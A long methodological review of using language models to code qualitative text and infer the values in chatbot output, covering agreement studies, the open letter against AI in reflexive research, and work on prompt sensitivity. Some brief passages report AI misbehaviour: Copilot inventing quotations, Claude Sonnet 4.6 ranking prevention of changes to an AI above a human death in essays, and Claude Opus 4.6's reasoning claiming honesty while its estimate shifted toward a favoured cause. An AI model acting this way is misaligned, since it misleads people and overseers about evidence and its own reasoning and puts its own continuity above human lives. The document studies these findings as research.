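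All three models assigned exactly the same codes to 445 answers (58.9%), with the share ranging from 38% to 82% depending on the question. For individual codes, the median agreement was 0.88 on a version of kappa for more than two coders. These figures are compatible because a single difference breaks the match for a whole answer. Suppose a codebook has 20 codes and the three models agree on each one 97% of the time. If their disagreements are independent, they will match on all 20 codes in 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of answers.

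Agreement was highest for codes that describe a concrete act. The models agreed perfectly about which students compared their answers with classmates'. They agreed less about which students checked whether an AI answer seemed plausible, with a kappa of 0.70 in the first survey and 0.50 in the second. Codes for unstated norms are more like the plausibility code, because the coder has to interpret vague sentences.

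A fourth model, Claude Fable 5, settled the disagreements. No person coded a sample for comparison, and Geng and colleagues state that the models' agreement shows reliability, not validity.

### GPT-5.4 and five human coders

*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with people on open coding, where coders don't share a list of codes, using 903 answers from doctoral students to six survey questions. The researchers measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of answers both coders put in the same group or both kept apart. The index is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. It averaged 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes.

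These averages give each question equal weight, although the two questions with the most answers had the lowest agreement on codes (0.44 and 0.35). Weighting by the number of answers lowers the average for codes to about 0.56. Bergmann and colleagues also report 0.68 for people, but only one person coded each question, and the figure compares that person's codes with the same person's themes. The study therefore doesn't show how well two people agree, or whether another human coder would have come closer than GPT-5.4 did.

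The index also doesn't measure whether the coders' labels agree. Two coders could group the answers identically, but one might label a group "students manage money badly" and the other might label it "universities underpay students". They would get a perfect score despite making opposite value judgments. Researchers studying norms would also have to compare the labels.

After seeing the model's results, all five human coders felt that its coding reflected their own. This included the person who coded the question about students' finances, where the index was only 0.35 for codes and 0.31 for themes. The reviewers who approved nearly all of Claude's value labels had the same kind of task, so their approval is weak evidence of how they would have labeled the text independently.

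### Claude and a specialist in disability

*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a smart speaker as sources of support. A researcher with expertise in disability and education carried out a reflexive thematic analysis in six phases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a description of the study and its participants and followed the same phases.

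The two analyses' groupings of the students' remarks scored 0.23 on a measure similar to the adjusted Rand index, well above chance but far from a match. The human analyst had a theme called "power dynamics" for remarks about who was in control, the kind of thing a study of norms looks for. Those remarks were split almost evenly among three of Claude's themes.

Markelius and colleagues conclude that Claude's codes tended to paraphrase where a person would interpret, and that the differences were systematic. They base this on the three remarks where the human and model codes were most similar and the three where they were least similar. Four of these six remarks show the problem with this conclusion.

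| What the student said | Human code | Claude's code |
|---|---|---|
| Robots may have hidden agendas "like sexism, racism, and ableism" | Concern over ableism and other biases | Concern about AI bias and discrimination |
| It listened like a sounding board, but it would be great if it helped with an essay | Sense of being listened to | Robot useful for practical tasks like emailing |
| It was lifelike, but it didn't let the student continue with the questions | Lifelike | Robot interrupts before user finishes speaking |
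| It was encouraging, soothed anxiety and broke the options down | Breaks it down | Robot's encouraging tone soothes anxiety |

The first row supports the researchers. The student named prejudice against disabled people, and Claude's code replaced it with a general term. In coding for norms, that kind of change removes the most important detail, namely who is at a disadvantage. In the second row, Claude's code left out the experience of being heard.

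The other two rows are less convincing. "Lifelike" and "Breaks it down" are also close to the students' words, and Claude's code for the third row records a complaint that the human code omits. One researcher rated Claude's codes for depth, accuracy and bias, but did not rate the human codes on the same scales. Each of these remarks also makes more than one point, so part of the difference is that the two coders chose different points. The six cases show that a model can oversimplify what a participant meant. To show that it does so systematically, several people would have to rate a random sample of codes without knowing which came from the model.

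### A codebook that got worse as it grew

Glaser's rule of comparing each incident with earlier ones requires a coder to maintain a growing set of categories. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) had a model try this on 1,500 short statements about how AI systems should behave. The model received the statements one at a time and had tools for editing its codebook. Its codes were useful and coherent at first, but as the statements accumulated, the codes became too broad or duplicated one another, and the model rarely corrected them. The paper gives no figures for this decline, and a newer model might do better.

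The researchers then adapted an existing list of values, and a person and a model each applied it to all the statements. A second person independently coded a tenth of them. On that sample, kappa was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between human and model. The model therefore agreed with a person about as well as another person did, but neither level of agreement was very high. The first coder had also seen the model's labels before finishing, and noticed that this made them more alert to the code for obedience.

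De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, describes another way to build a list of codes. The model codes each interview separately, then compares the resulting lists two at a time and merges duplicates until one list remains. The program keeps the quotations attached to each code and records every merge. In one analysis, this reduced 273 codes to 84. The method avoids one long session in which early mistakes persist, and a person can check each merge against the quotations. Merges can still be wrong, since two codes with similar names may cover very different passages.

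### Tests on model-generated text

Fewer tests have used model-written text, and most of those use a fixed list of codes, as in the studies of moral disputes and refusals. For open coding, the nearest equivalent to such a test is the review of Claude's value labels.

These results, like the tests on human text, suggest that model coders do well when a code has a clear definition and visible evidence, and less well when they have to infer a comparison or choose among several reasonable labels. Model-generated text is often repetitive, so a coder that misreads a stock sentence may repeat the error hundreds of times.

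### How the choice of coder can change a conclusion

A coder that is wrong equally often about everything mostly hides real differences. Unequal errors are more dangerous because they can make differences appear where none exist. For example, they could mislead a researcher who collects 500 answers from each of two chatbots to find out which more often implies that the user should do something else.

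In the first case, both chatbots have a true rate of 30%. A model coder finds 90% of the real instances, but it also wrongly marks 5% of chatbot A's other answers and 20% of chatbot B's, because chatbot B offers more alternatives of every kind. In the second case, chatbot B really does have the higher rate, but a cautious coder finds only 30% of the instances, as Opus 4.8 did with normative suggestions in refusals.

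| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, true rates | 30% | 30% | No |
| Case 1, coder with false alarms | 30.5% | 41% | Yes |
| Case 2, true rates | 30% | 40% | Yes |
| Case 2, cautious coder | 9% | 12% | No |

Collecting more answers would help in the second case, but in the first it would only make the false result look more certain. The prompt matters as much as the model. Telling the first coder to leave out a code when in doubt could make it behave more like the second. A researcher who tries several models and prompts and keeps the combination that gives the clearest result can unintentionally produce a false finding.

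Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured this problem, which they call "LLM hacking", in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for roughly one hypothesis in three, and small models for about half. More accurate models reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not eliminate it, and the risk was greater when the true effect was small. Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying a few models and rewording the prompt.

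The main remedy is to have people code a random sample, which also makes it possible to correct the model's rate:

corrected rate = model's rate in all answers + (human rate − model's rate in the sample)

If people code 100 of chatbot B's answers in the first case, they should find about 30 instances, while the model finds about 41. The researcher therefore subtracts 11 percentage points from the model's 41% to get 30%. Chatbot A needs a separate sample because the model makes different errors on its answers.

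The correction removes the bias, but poor labels still leave the corrected rate imprecise. For chatbot B, its standard error is about 4.1 points. The 100 human codes alone would give 4.6, so the model's labels for the other 400 answers add very little precision. For chatbot A, where the coder makes fewer mistakes, the standard error is about 3.1. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that human labels helped prevent false findings, while statistical corrections tended to reduce false findings but increase missed ones.

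All this treats the human codes as correct. If two coders agree as little as the two in the preference study, the correction moves the result towards one coder's reading, and using another coder's codes might have moved it elsewhere. The researcher should also choose the model and prompt before looking at the comparison of interest, and report how the result changes with other reasonable choices.

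### The open letter

Many qualitative researchers think no amount of checking would make a model an acceptable coder for reflexive work. In December 2025, *Qualitative Inquiry* published *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an open letter with 419 signatories from 32 countries. The letter, whose five authors include Braun and Clarke, rules out generative AI in every phase of reflexive analysis, including initial coding.

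Jowsey et al. (2025) give three reasons against using language models for reflexive qualitative analysis. The first is that a language model cannot make meaning, because it predicts text statistically without understanding the world or what words mean. The second is that qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice, since reflexive analysis needs a researcher who has a standpoint and can examine it. The third is that the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content. Jowsey et al. admit that this last reason is more ethical than methodological but regard all three as connected, as Glessmer (2026) notes with approval in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*.

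The letter objects to using models for reflexive and similar approaches, a narrower position than its critics sometimes suggest. It accepts that software can automate word-counting methods such as content analysis. Much of the model coding described here, such as applying a fixed codebook to refusals, aims at reliable counts and is closer to content analysis. The objection applies more strongly to a study that asks a model to generate themes and then cites Braun and Clarke. Another position paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* (2025), concludes that the risks outweigh the benefits for qualitative research in general.

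### The replies

Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Positions*, 2026) reply that rejecting generative AI completely could isolate qualitative research and prevent its methods from developing. They compare generative AI with the software that researchers already use to organise their codes, and consider it legitimate when the researcher controls it closely. The comparison is limited because a language model proposes codes, while the older software mostly stores codes that a person has chosen.

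In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh (2026) shares the signatories' main concerns, including those about meaning and the environment, but denies that they justify a total ban. Greenhalgh would instead ask who has the authority to decide what the data mean, and distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by a person. This distinction seems right to me but is hard to apply. A researcher who approves a model's codes without first reading the texts is formally in charge, even though the model has shaped most of the analysis.

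De Paoli, whose reply is the most combative, borrows from Alan Turing to argue that nobody can settle whether a machine "really" understands, so researchers should test whether a person and a model working together can produce an analysis close enough to a human one. Jowsey and colleagues had published such a test, in which Microsoft's Copilot analysed five sets of interviews and discussions. In one set, about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, Copilot found no themes for the 21 professionals interviewed, and it made up seven of its eight quotations.

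De Paoli repeated that analysis with GPT-4o, giving it one interview at a time and separating the steps. This produced themes for both parents and professionals, and all 21 quotations that De Paoli checked came from the interviews, though four had been shortened. Copilot's failure is therefore weak evidence of what a better procedure can achieve. But the new themes have titles such as "Support Systems and Community" and "Emotional Challenges in Parenting", which Braun and Clarke would call topic summaries. Working alone, De Paoli matched them to the original study's themes mainly by comparing titles. The experiment counters the criticism that models invent their evidence, but it doesn't show that they can interpret it.

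In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer (2026) object to treating generative AI as a single method. Many models are open, and researchers can run and configure them on their own computers. Ibrahim and colleagues see these models as the latest in a series of computational tools for studying text, and find their ability to take account of context useful. They suggest that researchers analyse part of the data themselves before comparing their analysis with the model's, and keep a record of how their prompts changed. They would also use a model to look for rival readings and for cases that contradict a theme.

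That last use avoids much of the dispute, because a model doesn't need to understand a passage to draw a person's attention to it. *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) describes a study of classroom discussions in which a model counted a pupil's personal story as evidence for an argument. The human analysts had wrongly dismissed the story, and they had to reconsider what they meant by reasoning. Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research, so the choice of examples may be favourable. Still, this one illustrates how a model can be useful as a second reader even when nobody accepts its labels as final.

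The two sides are often addressing different questions. If reflexive analysis is by definition the work of a person with a standpoint, no experiment can show a model doing it, and De Paoli's results are irrelevant. But a model's codes might still be useful for other kinds of analysis, or for helping a person do reflexive analysis.

### When a model wrote the text as well

The letter is mainly about research on people. Its objection that a model cannot make meaning concerns the coder, so it still applies when the text comes from a chatbot, but it is easier to handle. A coder who replaces an interviewee's "ableism" with "discrimination" misrepresents what that person meant. A chatbot's answer has no such person behind it, and researchers studying the chatbot's norms can ask what the answer conveys to its readers. The model coder's label is then a prediction of how people would read the text,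 which researchers can test by asking them.

This works best where readers mostly agree. It works less well for a passage like the one about the kolam, where an insider objected to something many outsiders would accept. A single predicted reading would hide that disagreement, and it might well be the outsiders' reading, because more outsiders than insiders have written the text that models learn from.

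The argument that qualitative research should be human work is weaker when a model wrote the text, because the text isn't an account of anyone's life. But part of the argument is stronger, because a model coder may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the text, as Claude may when it codes text by Claude. People have many of the same blind spots, but researchers can recruit readers who differ in age, religion or nationality, as *TALES* did with region and language, and ask them what they noticed. Using models from several companies is a weaker safeguard, because those models learn from much of the same writing.

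The objection about environmental and human harm applies whether a person or a model wrote the text. Anyone who accepts it fully should also hesitate to generate thousands of new answers for a study, and might study only existing answers. Coding with a model requires still more generated text. With three coders and an adjudicator, Geng and colleagues needed nearly 2,600 model responses to code 756 short answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much human work it saves, and it would save very little in a study of 72 answers like Yuan's.

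## Religious language in financial advice, and whether a theme shows a value of the model

Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write 432 short emails from financial advisers to clients. They then used ChatGPT to help find the themes, so it was coding some text it had written itself. Only 12% to 18% of the emails, depending on the model and the subject, were free of what the researchers call religious bias. Clients usually expect financial advice to be neutral, but nearly all the prompts had mentioned somebody's religion, which makes the figure less alarming.

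Every prompt began with some version of "Write a short email from a financial advisor to a financial client". Each email was about the importance of investing in global stocks, buying a house or buying life insurance. The researchers described the advisor as Christian, Muslim or Hindu, or left religion out, and did the same for the client, which gave 16 pairings. Three researchers each sent all 48 prompts (16 pairings for each of three subjects) to all three models.

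### Codes and themes

The researchers coded each email independently, using rules they had agreed on beforehand, then resolved their disagreements in a meeting. They don't report how often their codes matched before the meeting.

| What they coded | Options | Examples or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of bias | Explicit | "Halal", "stewardship", "dharma", quotations from scripture |
| | Implicit | "Planting seeds", references to values or beliefs |
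| | None | No religious language |
| Whose religion | Adviser's, client's or shared | Which person's faith the email invokes |
| Pairing | In-group or out-group | Whether adviser and client have the same religion |

Bias was explicit in 83% of Gemini's emails, 73% of ChatGPT's and 72% of Grok's. A separate qualitative analysis produced five themes, and an email could have more than one.

| Theme | Emails out of 432 | What it covers |
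|---|---|---|
| Religious framing | 374 | Finance as a religious duty, greetings such as "Assalamu Alaikum", scripture |
| Technical framing | 320 | Risk, return, diversification, tax |
| Communication style | 242 | Formal or deferential wording |
| Cultural signaling | 232 | Terms tied to one tradition, such as "Sharia" or "Lakshmi" |
| Neutral | 3 | None of the above |

Khan and colleagues call their analysis reflexive and cite Braun and Clarke, but they used ChatGPT to help generate the codes. The signatories of the open letter on reflexive research would rule that out. Khan and colleagues read all the emails first, reviewed ChatGPT's codes and compared the counts with keyword searches. They don't report comparing its codes with codes that a person produced independently. They found that ChatGPT's own emails had the most balanced mix of themes. Nothing suggests that ChatGPT's coding favoured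 its own emails, but another coder should check this kind of result.

Some of the counts depend heavily on how the themes were defined. An email that discusses only diversification counts as technical rather than neutral, even though it contains no religious language. In the breakdown by subject, technical framing appears in 47 stock emails but only 11 insurance emails. The breakdown adds up to about a third of the overall counts, probably because it covers one run of each prompt. The researchers infer that models prefer moral and emotional language when a family needs protection. However, their examples of technical terms, such as return on investment and equity, mostly come from investing, and an insurance email could explain premiums and cover in detail without using any of them.

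The paper also reports that every theme was more frequent when adviser and client differed in religion. They differed in 12 of the 16 pairings, so those pairings would have higher total counts even if the rates were identical.

### What the prompt contributed

Fifteen of the 16 pairings name at least one religion. The other names none, and the coders found no religious bias in any of its 27 emails. The published percentages imply that about 66 of all 432 emails were unbiased. Excluding those 27 leaves about 39 unbiased emails out of 405, or about 10%.

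The models therefore used religious language about 90% of the time when the prompt mentioned religion, and never when it didn't. The headline figure combines these two rates, so it depends on the share of prompts mentioning religion, which the researchers chose. If half the prompts had left religion out, about 55% of the emails would have been unbiased, with no change in how the models behaved.

One of the study's regressions has a similar problem. It predicts how explicit the bias was from whether an email contained "in-group bias" or "out-group bias". Both predictors are zero when the coders found no bias, so they were almost certain to predict the outcome well.

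When adviser and client had the same named religion, the emails explicitly invoked it in 24 of 27 combinations of religion, subject and model. In one email, ChatGPT has a Muslim adviser tell a Muslim client that planning ahead is "part of fulfilling our duty to family and community". This shows that the model treated religion as relevant to life insurance. It is weak evidence that the model assumed anything more, because religion was the only information the prompt gave about either person.

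When the prompt gave a religion for the adviser but not for the client, the emails invoked the adviser's religion in 21 of 27 combinations (78%). Each combination covers three emails, 81 in total, but Khan and colleagues don't say how many of the three had to invoke the religion for the combination to count. They conclude that the models assumed the client shared the adviser's faith. That assumption would be better evidence of an unstated norm, because nothing in the prompt supports it.

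But the code applies whenever the adviser invokes their own religion, whether or not they assume the client shares it. It would cover "My faith has taught me to plan ahead", which implies nothing about the client, as well as "Our faith teaches us to plan ahead", which assumes a shared faith. The 21 combinations are therefore an upper limit on how often the models projected the adviser's religion onto the client. The researchers prepared a file of all the prompts and emails, so someone could recode these 81 emails to separate "my faith" from "our faith".

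Even when models write "my faith", they may only be using every detail they receive. A person asked to write an email from a Christian financial adviser might also assume that the word "Christian" was there for a reason. Researchers could test this with an irrelevant detail, such as a left-handed adviser. If the emails mentioned left-handedness as often as faith, the models would be using whatever they were given. If the emails left it out, the models would be treating religion as especially relevant to money, which is closer to a norm.

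### "Bias" as a value judgment

Khan and colleagues define religious bias as systematic differences in religious language between emails to or from people of different religions. By this definition, any adaptation to a client's faith is bias. If Grok writes to a Muslim client that Sharia-compliant investments may suit their values, the email counts as biased. But a client who avoids interest on religious grounds might consider the suggestion good advice and complain if the adviser left it out.

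The word "bias" therefore adds a judgment that advice should be the same for every client unless they ask for something else. There are good reasons for this view. Clients differ in how observant they are, and the researchers note that an email about Sharia-compliant products may leave out conventional ones that a Muslim client would have liked to consider. But they say religious tailoring can be appropriate, and they didn't test whether it helped or harmed anyone. "Religious language present" would have been a more accurate name for the code, and coders could then have judged separately whether the client had given a reason to use such language.

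The implicit code depends even more on the coder's judgment. "Planting seeds" is a common metaphor for saving, and secular advisers also talk about their clients' values. The coders recorded the pairing as well as the language, so they presumably knew when an email came from a Christian adviser. They may have read a phrase as biblical that they would have considered secular in an email from an adviser of no stated religion. To prevent this, the team could have removed names, greetings and other obvious clues from some emails and asked new coders to judge the rest.

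### Running the prompts in two countries

A researcher in Japan and another in the United States ran the prompts in May 2025, and a third ran them in the United States about a month later. All used the free versions of the chatbots and tried to keep earlier conversations from influencing the answers. Khan and colleagues scored each email 0 for no bias, 1 for implicit bias and 2 for explicit bias. They found no significant difference between the countries but reported that bias fell by about 15% over time.

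The evidence for a fall is weaker than this suggests. The first researcher's emails scored 0.042 points higher than the second's and 0.146 points higher than the third's. These differences average 0.094, exactly the reported gap between Japan and the United States, so the first researcher must have been the one in Japan. The reported fall therefore compares Japan in May with the United States a month later. The two researchers in the United States differed by only 0.104 points, which chance alone could probably explain. Also, 0.146 points is about 9% of the first researcher's average score of 1.67, not 15%.

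Each researcher ran each prompt only once per model, so the comparison includes the ordinary variation between runs. Several runs by each person on each date would have shown how large that variation was. The study also doesn't give the versions of the three chatbots, so even a clear difference between the two dates would have been hard to explain.

Once the companies withdraw those models, nobody can test them with a prompt about a left-handed adviser. If researchers run the test on a current chatbot and it never mentions religion, that would only show that the original finding no longer applies, and the finding may still have been correct for 2025. Models with published weights are safer to study because anyone who keeps a copy can run new prompts on it years later.

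### Four claims about a theme

Suppose careful coders agree that an email presents life insurance as a religious duty. One could then make several claims, each of which requires more evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the financial emails provide |
|---|---|---|
| The text expresses the value | A passage and a defensible reading | ChatGPT's email about duty to family and community |
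| The model tends to express it | Repeated outputs and reliable coding | Shared religious language in 24 of 27 same-faith combinations |
| The tendency survives changes of wording and task | New phrasings, formats and situations | Three subjects, but one sentence pattern and only emails |
| The model holds the value | Disputed | None |

Thematic coding can show what a text expresses and, with enough texts, a model's tendency to express it. Researchers have to change the prompts to find out whether that tendency holds in other contexts. Most experiments of this kind have used questionnaires and choices between options because their results are easier to compare than coded prose.

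### Changing the wording

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested language models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales. Many models didn't choose an answer unless the prompt forced them to. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B about each statement in ten slightly different wordings. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". It switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 statements, and Mistral did so on 14.

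When the same two models wrote short opinion pieces, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and Mistral on 23. Neither switched in the other direction. This pattern suggests that part of the change came from a general tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements or to dispute statements in prose, not from the political content. Either way, the questionnaire poorly predicted what the models would write. Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers limit their claims to the setting they tested.

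Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and varied the wording, language and format. The larger models were about as consistent as the human participants, or more so. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means complete reversal, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 across related questions on the same topic, and people averaged 0.29. Models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on women's rights.

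The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Moore and colleagues found their best results in models much larger than Mistral 7B. They also averaged the distance between answers, while Röttger and colleagues counted a statement as contradictory if even one wording reversed the answer. A model that reverses its answer on one wording in ten would look fairly consistent by the first measure and inconsistent by the second. These models are now old, but the choice of measure still affects how consistent a model appears.

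Newer models have mostly made the same decisions when researchers reworded prompts about specific choices. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made clinical decisions that involved conflicting values. Rewording the value-laden phrases changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 3% that changed when the researchers repeated the original prompt. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts and likewise found no reliable change in which problem four models would deal with first.

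Questionnaire results remain less stable. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), answers to a standard values questionnaire varied by 9.3% across five versions of the prompt, compared with 2.5% for decisions in described situations. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes recent work with World Values Survey questions, in which even the larger models were sensitive to paraphrasing and the order of the options. This is fairly good news for thematic coding, which mostly examines answers to specific requests rather than questionnaires.

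### Changing the task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices, either as standalone questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Some choices were between countries, such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the pattern of choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording the question while keeping the task the same did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the randomness setting did so in 8 of 150 (5%), about what chance would produce.

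In a second experiment, the models chose between outcomes such as saving lives, receiving money and preventing an AI system's shutdown. Their broad ranking of these outcomes hardly changed across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other tasks.

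Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, or how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this gap would arise by chance, because five imprecise estimates would differ even if the true rate were the same in every setting. Even so, anyone who says that a model values one life at a certain sum of money needs to specify what the model was writing at the time.

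These results could mean that a model's preferences change with the task, or that it predicts what a typical Reddit post or school essay would say. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. A person who writes both speeches and advertisements would also vary what they write without changing their values. For coded text, the cause may not matter much, since readers see the same words either way. The same is true of relationship advice, where asking models to write in the forum's style narrowed the gap between them and people.

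Trhlik and colleagues' exploratory test with free-form writing found much smaller effects. Nine models wrote 2,500 texts each, which the researchers scored for emotions and personality traits. The models' rankings changed with the task, but the typical difference was only 0.3 percentage points. Emotions and personality traits are not norms, so a better test would take the same advice written as an email, a leaflet and a phone script, and code each version for norms.

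### A preference for growth over care

Researchers can also look for a stable tendency across many different situations. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and advice from men and women. Each dilemma had two options, and GPT-4o named the main value behind each, such as "fulfillment" for moving to a city and "stability" for staying in a small town. The researchers sorted 2,288 such values into four groups, using the same procedure as *Values in the Wild*.

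They then calculated how often each value won:

Rᵢ = (Rᵢⱼ + Rᵢₖ + Rᵢₗ) / 3

Rᵢⱼ is the share of dilemmas between values *i* and *j* in which the model chose *i*, and the other two terms compare *i* with the remaining values. "Benevolence and connection" had the lowest score in all three models. "Exploration and growth" scored higher in all four forums, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 model-forum combinations.

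The tendency therefore extends across several subjects. The financial emails can't show this for religious duty. About 92.5% of choices also stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options. But the models had to pick one of two options without explanation, and Chen and colleagues list this forced choice and the limited range of prompts as limitations.

The scores also don't separate the models' preferences from the situations people post about. Suppose that people who ask whether to leave a friend usually describe a friendship that is already failing. Most advisers would then recommend leaving, even if they valued connection highly, and growth would score above connection because of the dilemmas people post on Reddit. Without people's choices on the same dilemmas, it is hard to tell whether the models put growth first or gave the advice most people would give.

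### Stated values and choices

A seemingly simpler method is to ask a model which values it follows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' stated rankings of 16 values with rankings based on their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. It measured the match with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

When the models had to choose a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the match between the values they stated and the choices they made varied widely. It improved considerably when they could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions. For Llama 3.1 405B it rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, apparently because the weakest preferences dropped out. When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the match fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many had chosen so few sides that there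 was little left to rank, so the drop doesn't show that they acted against their stated values.

Models also fail to follow their stated values when they write. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote in 4,941 scenarios and found consistent mismatches, even when the models first reasoned explicitly about values. So a model's stated values are poor evidence for or against a theme in its advice.

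### Whether the model holds the value

Some researchers avoid saying that models have values. Röttger and colleagues write that values are "manifested in" models, because the other wording encourages people to imagine a human-like mind with fixed opinions. They cite the view that a model is like a role-player who can play many characters. Their own results suggested something in between, since a few opinions stayed the same whatever the prompt and others varied as if the model were drawing from a range of views. They expected further training to make models more stable.

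Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, accept that a model's outputs may consistently support a value, but say that models don't "hold" values in the psychological sense. They treat the values extracted from a text as plausible implications of it and warn against attributing them to its author. They apply this warning to human authors too, since a novelist can write a convincing sermon without believing it.

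Other researchers make a stronger claim. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted a single scale of preferences to the choices 23 models made among 500 outcomes. The scale fitted larger models better, different companies' models became more alike, and the results persisted after translation into seven languages. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also found a concentrated "value core" in advanced models, but describes the expression of values as a distribution, because answers vary when researchers repeat a question.

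Much of this disagreement is about what it means for a model to hold a value. If it means a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes over others, experiments can test for it, and the evidence supports broad priorities, such as saving lives over receiving money, better than it supports fine rankings or exact exchange rates. If holding a value requires caring about it or endorsing it on reflection, consistent choices aren't enough to show that a model holds one, and coding more emails wouldn't help.

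Even a very stable tendency may have several explanations. If chatbots always gave Christian advisers religious language, they might be doing so to favour religion, to respect the adviser's identity or to use every word in the prompt. All three would produce the same theme. Comparison with the left-handed adviser could help rule out the last explanation, but separating the other two would need further comparisons.

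Paired prompts can also reveal a preference that no reader would find in a single answer. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models to estimate how many spots all the world's giraffes have in total. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that would fund the good cause. The researchers infer that the models' moral preferences influenced the answers, but they don't claim that the models pursue those preferences in every context.

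In one case, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. In the summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, the estimate started at 54 million and ended at 36 million, while the summary repeatedly stated that the estimate was honest and ignored the bet. A coder could reasonably label this text "honesty", because that is the value it expresses, but the label would miss the preference that seems to have lowered the estimate.
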